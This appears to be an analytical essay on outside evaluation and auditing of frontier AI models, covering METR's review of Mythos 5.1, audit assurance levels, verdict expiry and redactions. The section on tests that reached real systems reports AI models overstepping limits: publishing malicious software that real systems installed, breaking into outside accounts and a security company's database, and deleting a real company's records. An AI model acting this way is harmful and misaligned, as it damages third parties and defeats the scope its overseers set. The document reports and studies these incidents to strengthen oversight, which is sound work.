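METR also briefly assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, and the card includes METR's statement. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own "low" rating for automated R&D. The findings are consistent with that rating, but METR's work was narrower than a reader might assume from Anthropic's description.

METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran three tests of its own. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but performed below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several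 weeks.

METR stated that its work was not meant to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold in its policies. It also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model, Mythos Preview, helped them when they reported in a survey that it made them about four times as productive on average. If so, the staff surveys exaggerate AI's usefulness, which would make a "low" rating easier to justify. But it would also be another reason not to base a verdict on what employees say about their own work.

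### Tests that reached real systems

On 30 July, six days after publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It found a fourth in August. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In each, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

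Anthropic later published a detailed assessment of the incidents.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real |
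| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After further tests, it decided that this was too generous. It now thinks the models read the evidence in a biased way that let them carry on, and were reckless in pursuing their task. It is most concerned about Mythos 5. Anthropic admits that it should not have used what a model said to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

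Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much a clean result depends on which transcripts are searched. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting material for METR, it noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million in a first pass for closer review, and found no other cases as severe as the four.

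The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but nobody had found it by the time Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February and METR reviewed the report in March, so neither could have taken it into account. The incident involved an early version of the model in a test, so METR's remark about weeks of *public* use without a major incident was still accurate. But METR might well have given that record less weight if it had known about the incident.

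In its earlier risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It still rated the overall risk "very low" and did not think the errors posed significant risks for that model, but it warned that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

The clearest documented gap is in behavioural testing. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added such a test and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

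In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in similar behaviour about 30% of the time. This does not contradict the figure of less than 0.01% for use inside Anthropic, since that figure covers all kinds of ordinary work. Suppose that one response in 10,000 involves a situation like the exercise, and that a model misbehaves in 30% of those. The overall rate is then

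0.3 × 1/10,000 = 0.003%,

which is comfortably below 0.01%. An average over all responses can therefore look reassuring even if the model often behaves dangerously in one rare situation. Anthropic cautions that the simulation may not predict what the models would do in the real world, and says that its released products have safeguards that the test models lacked. It found that the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

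The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, this time with access that the testers had given it deliberately. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, that it was still analysing both this incident and those it had disclosed in July. The card for Mythos 5.1 came out the next day, with these findings still open. Anthropic did account for this in its verdict by worsening the rating instead of waiting for the analysis, whereas the Nimrod's project team had called an unresolved hazard "Tolerable".

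Anthropic has also commissioned METR to investigate the four incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators.

### Audits of the whole company

METR reviews the documents and models that a developer agrees to show it. Brundage and colleagues argue in their January 2026 proposal that this is typical of outside assessments that use non-public information. Developers arrange these assessments under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can influence when they happen, what they cover and what gets published. Readers often can't tell under what conditions a test took place, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result, which makes it hard to compare different developers' published results.

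They want auditors to examine a whole company, including its computing hardware, security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The four incidents support this. All happened in testing, and one involved a model that Anthropic used only for research. A check limited to released products would have missed that incident. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a more capable model that such a check would also miss, because Anthropic has no plans to release it. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

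The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would choose their own criteria, whereas Evolv's testers largely accepted the company's. They would also have to disclose financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose a new nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could punish bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. Such a body could have asked why a finding on X's recommender system disappeared when the platform changed auditors. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, and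 would benefit from greater demand for audits, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### Why an assurance level looks like a grade

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors have deeper access and rely less on what the company says. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

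A company with serious defects could advertise an "AAL-2 audit", and many customers would assume that level 2 was safer than level 1. This mistake is more likely because the label resembles others in the field.

| Label | What it describes | What a higher level means |
|---|---|---|
| "Very low", "low" | The risk of a catastrophe | More danger |
| CB-1, CB-2 | A model's ability to help people make chemical or biological weapons | More danger |
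| ASL-3 | The protections that Anthropic applies to a model | Stronger protection |
| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Confidence in an audit's conclusions | More thorough checking, whatever the auditors found |

AAL-3, an audit's assurance level, is easy to confuse with ASL-3, which refers to a model's protections. A model can have ASL-3 protections that no auditor has checked. An audit summary should therefore always give the conclusion with the assurance level. A summary such as "AAL-2: the auditors found that the safeguards did not work" would be hard to misunderstand.

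### Verdicts that expire

An AI company can change a model, its safeguards or the way people use it within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when an important assumption fails. They also propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, along with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a serious incident or a new release.

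Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 listed conditions under which its verdict would also apply to later models. METR suggested adding the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. If one did, possibly with weaker safeguards, the argument that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research at other developers would be much weaker.

The 2026 reviews show that conclusions can quickly go out of date. METR completed its review of the February risk report on 27 April and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. The "very low" verdict in the Opus 5 card lasted three weeks, until the August risk report.

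Annual audits alone would be too slow to keep up with new models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028, which would suit a company's governance and security practices better than its latest model. The EU's yearly audits of online platforms have the same limitation, though a platform's systems usually change less in a year than a frontier developer's models do.

Existing rules have already brought outside evaluators into risk assessment. Anthropic uses one framework to comply with several of these rules, including California's SB-53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, outside evaluators test its models and their results inform its risk verdicts and release decisions, but Anthropic still draws the conclusions and writes the system card.

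### What developers keep confidential

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic says it redacts text from its risk reports if the text would help people misuse a model or would reveal commercially sensitive information without a comparable public benefit. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, since criminals and governments already misuse AI systems. Some evidence also takes an expert to interpret.

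Critics can reply that the verdict sometimes depends on the missing evidence. Anthropic's tests can no longer show that its models fall short of automating AI research, so it relies more on internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its work. Because it redacted many of these measures from the public version of the August report, readers can't check some of the most important evidence for the "low" rating for automated R&D.

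An outsider with access to the full text can settle part of this dispute. METR read the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR assessed whether Anthropic's reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the hidden text affected METR's disagreements with the company. It considered the redactions reasonable overall, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

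This check covers only what Anthropic removed from the report. METR also received private information that had never been in the report, and did not judge whether Anthropic should have included that information. Reviewers can also withhold information. In its September statement on Mythos 5.1, METR disclosed that it had used an additional source of evidence but could not say what it was.

The August report appeared without an outside review of this kind. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, had the authority to request one but had not done so. He thinks the Trust should at least request one for the next report.
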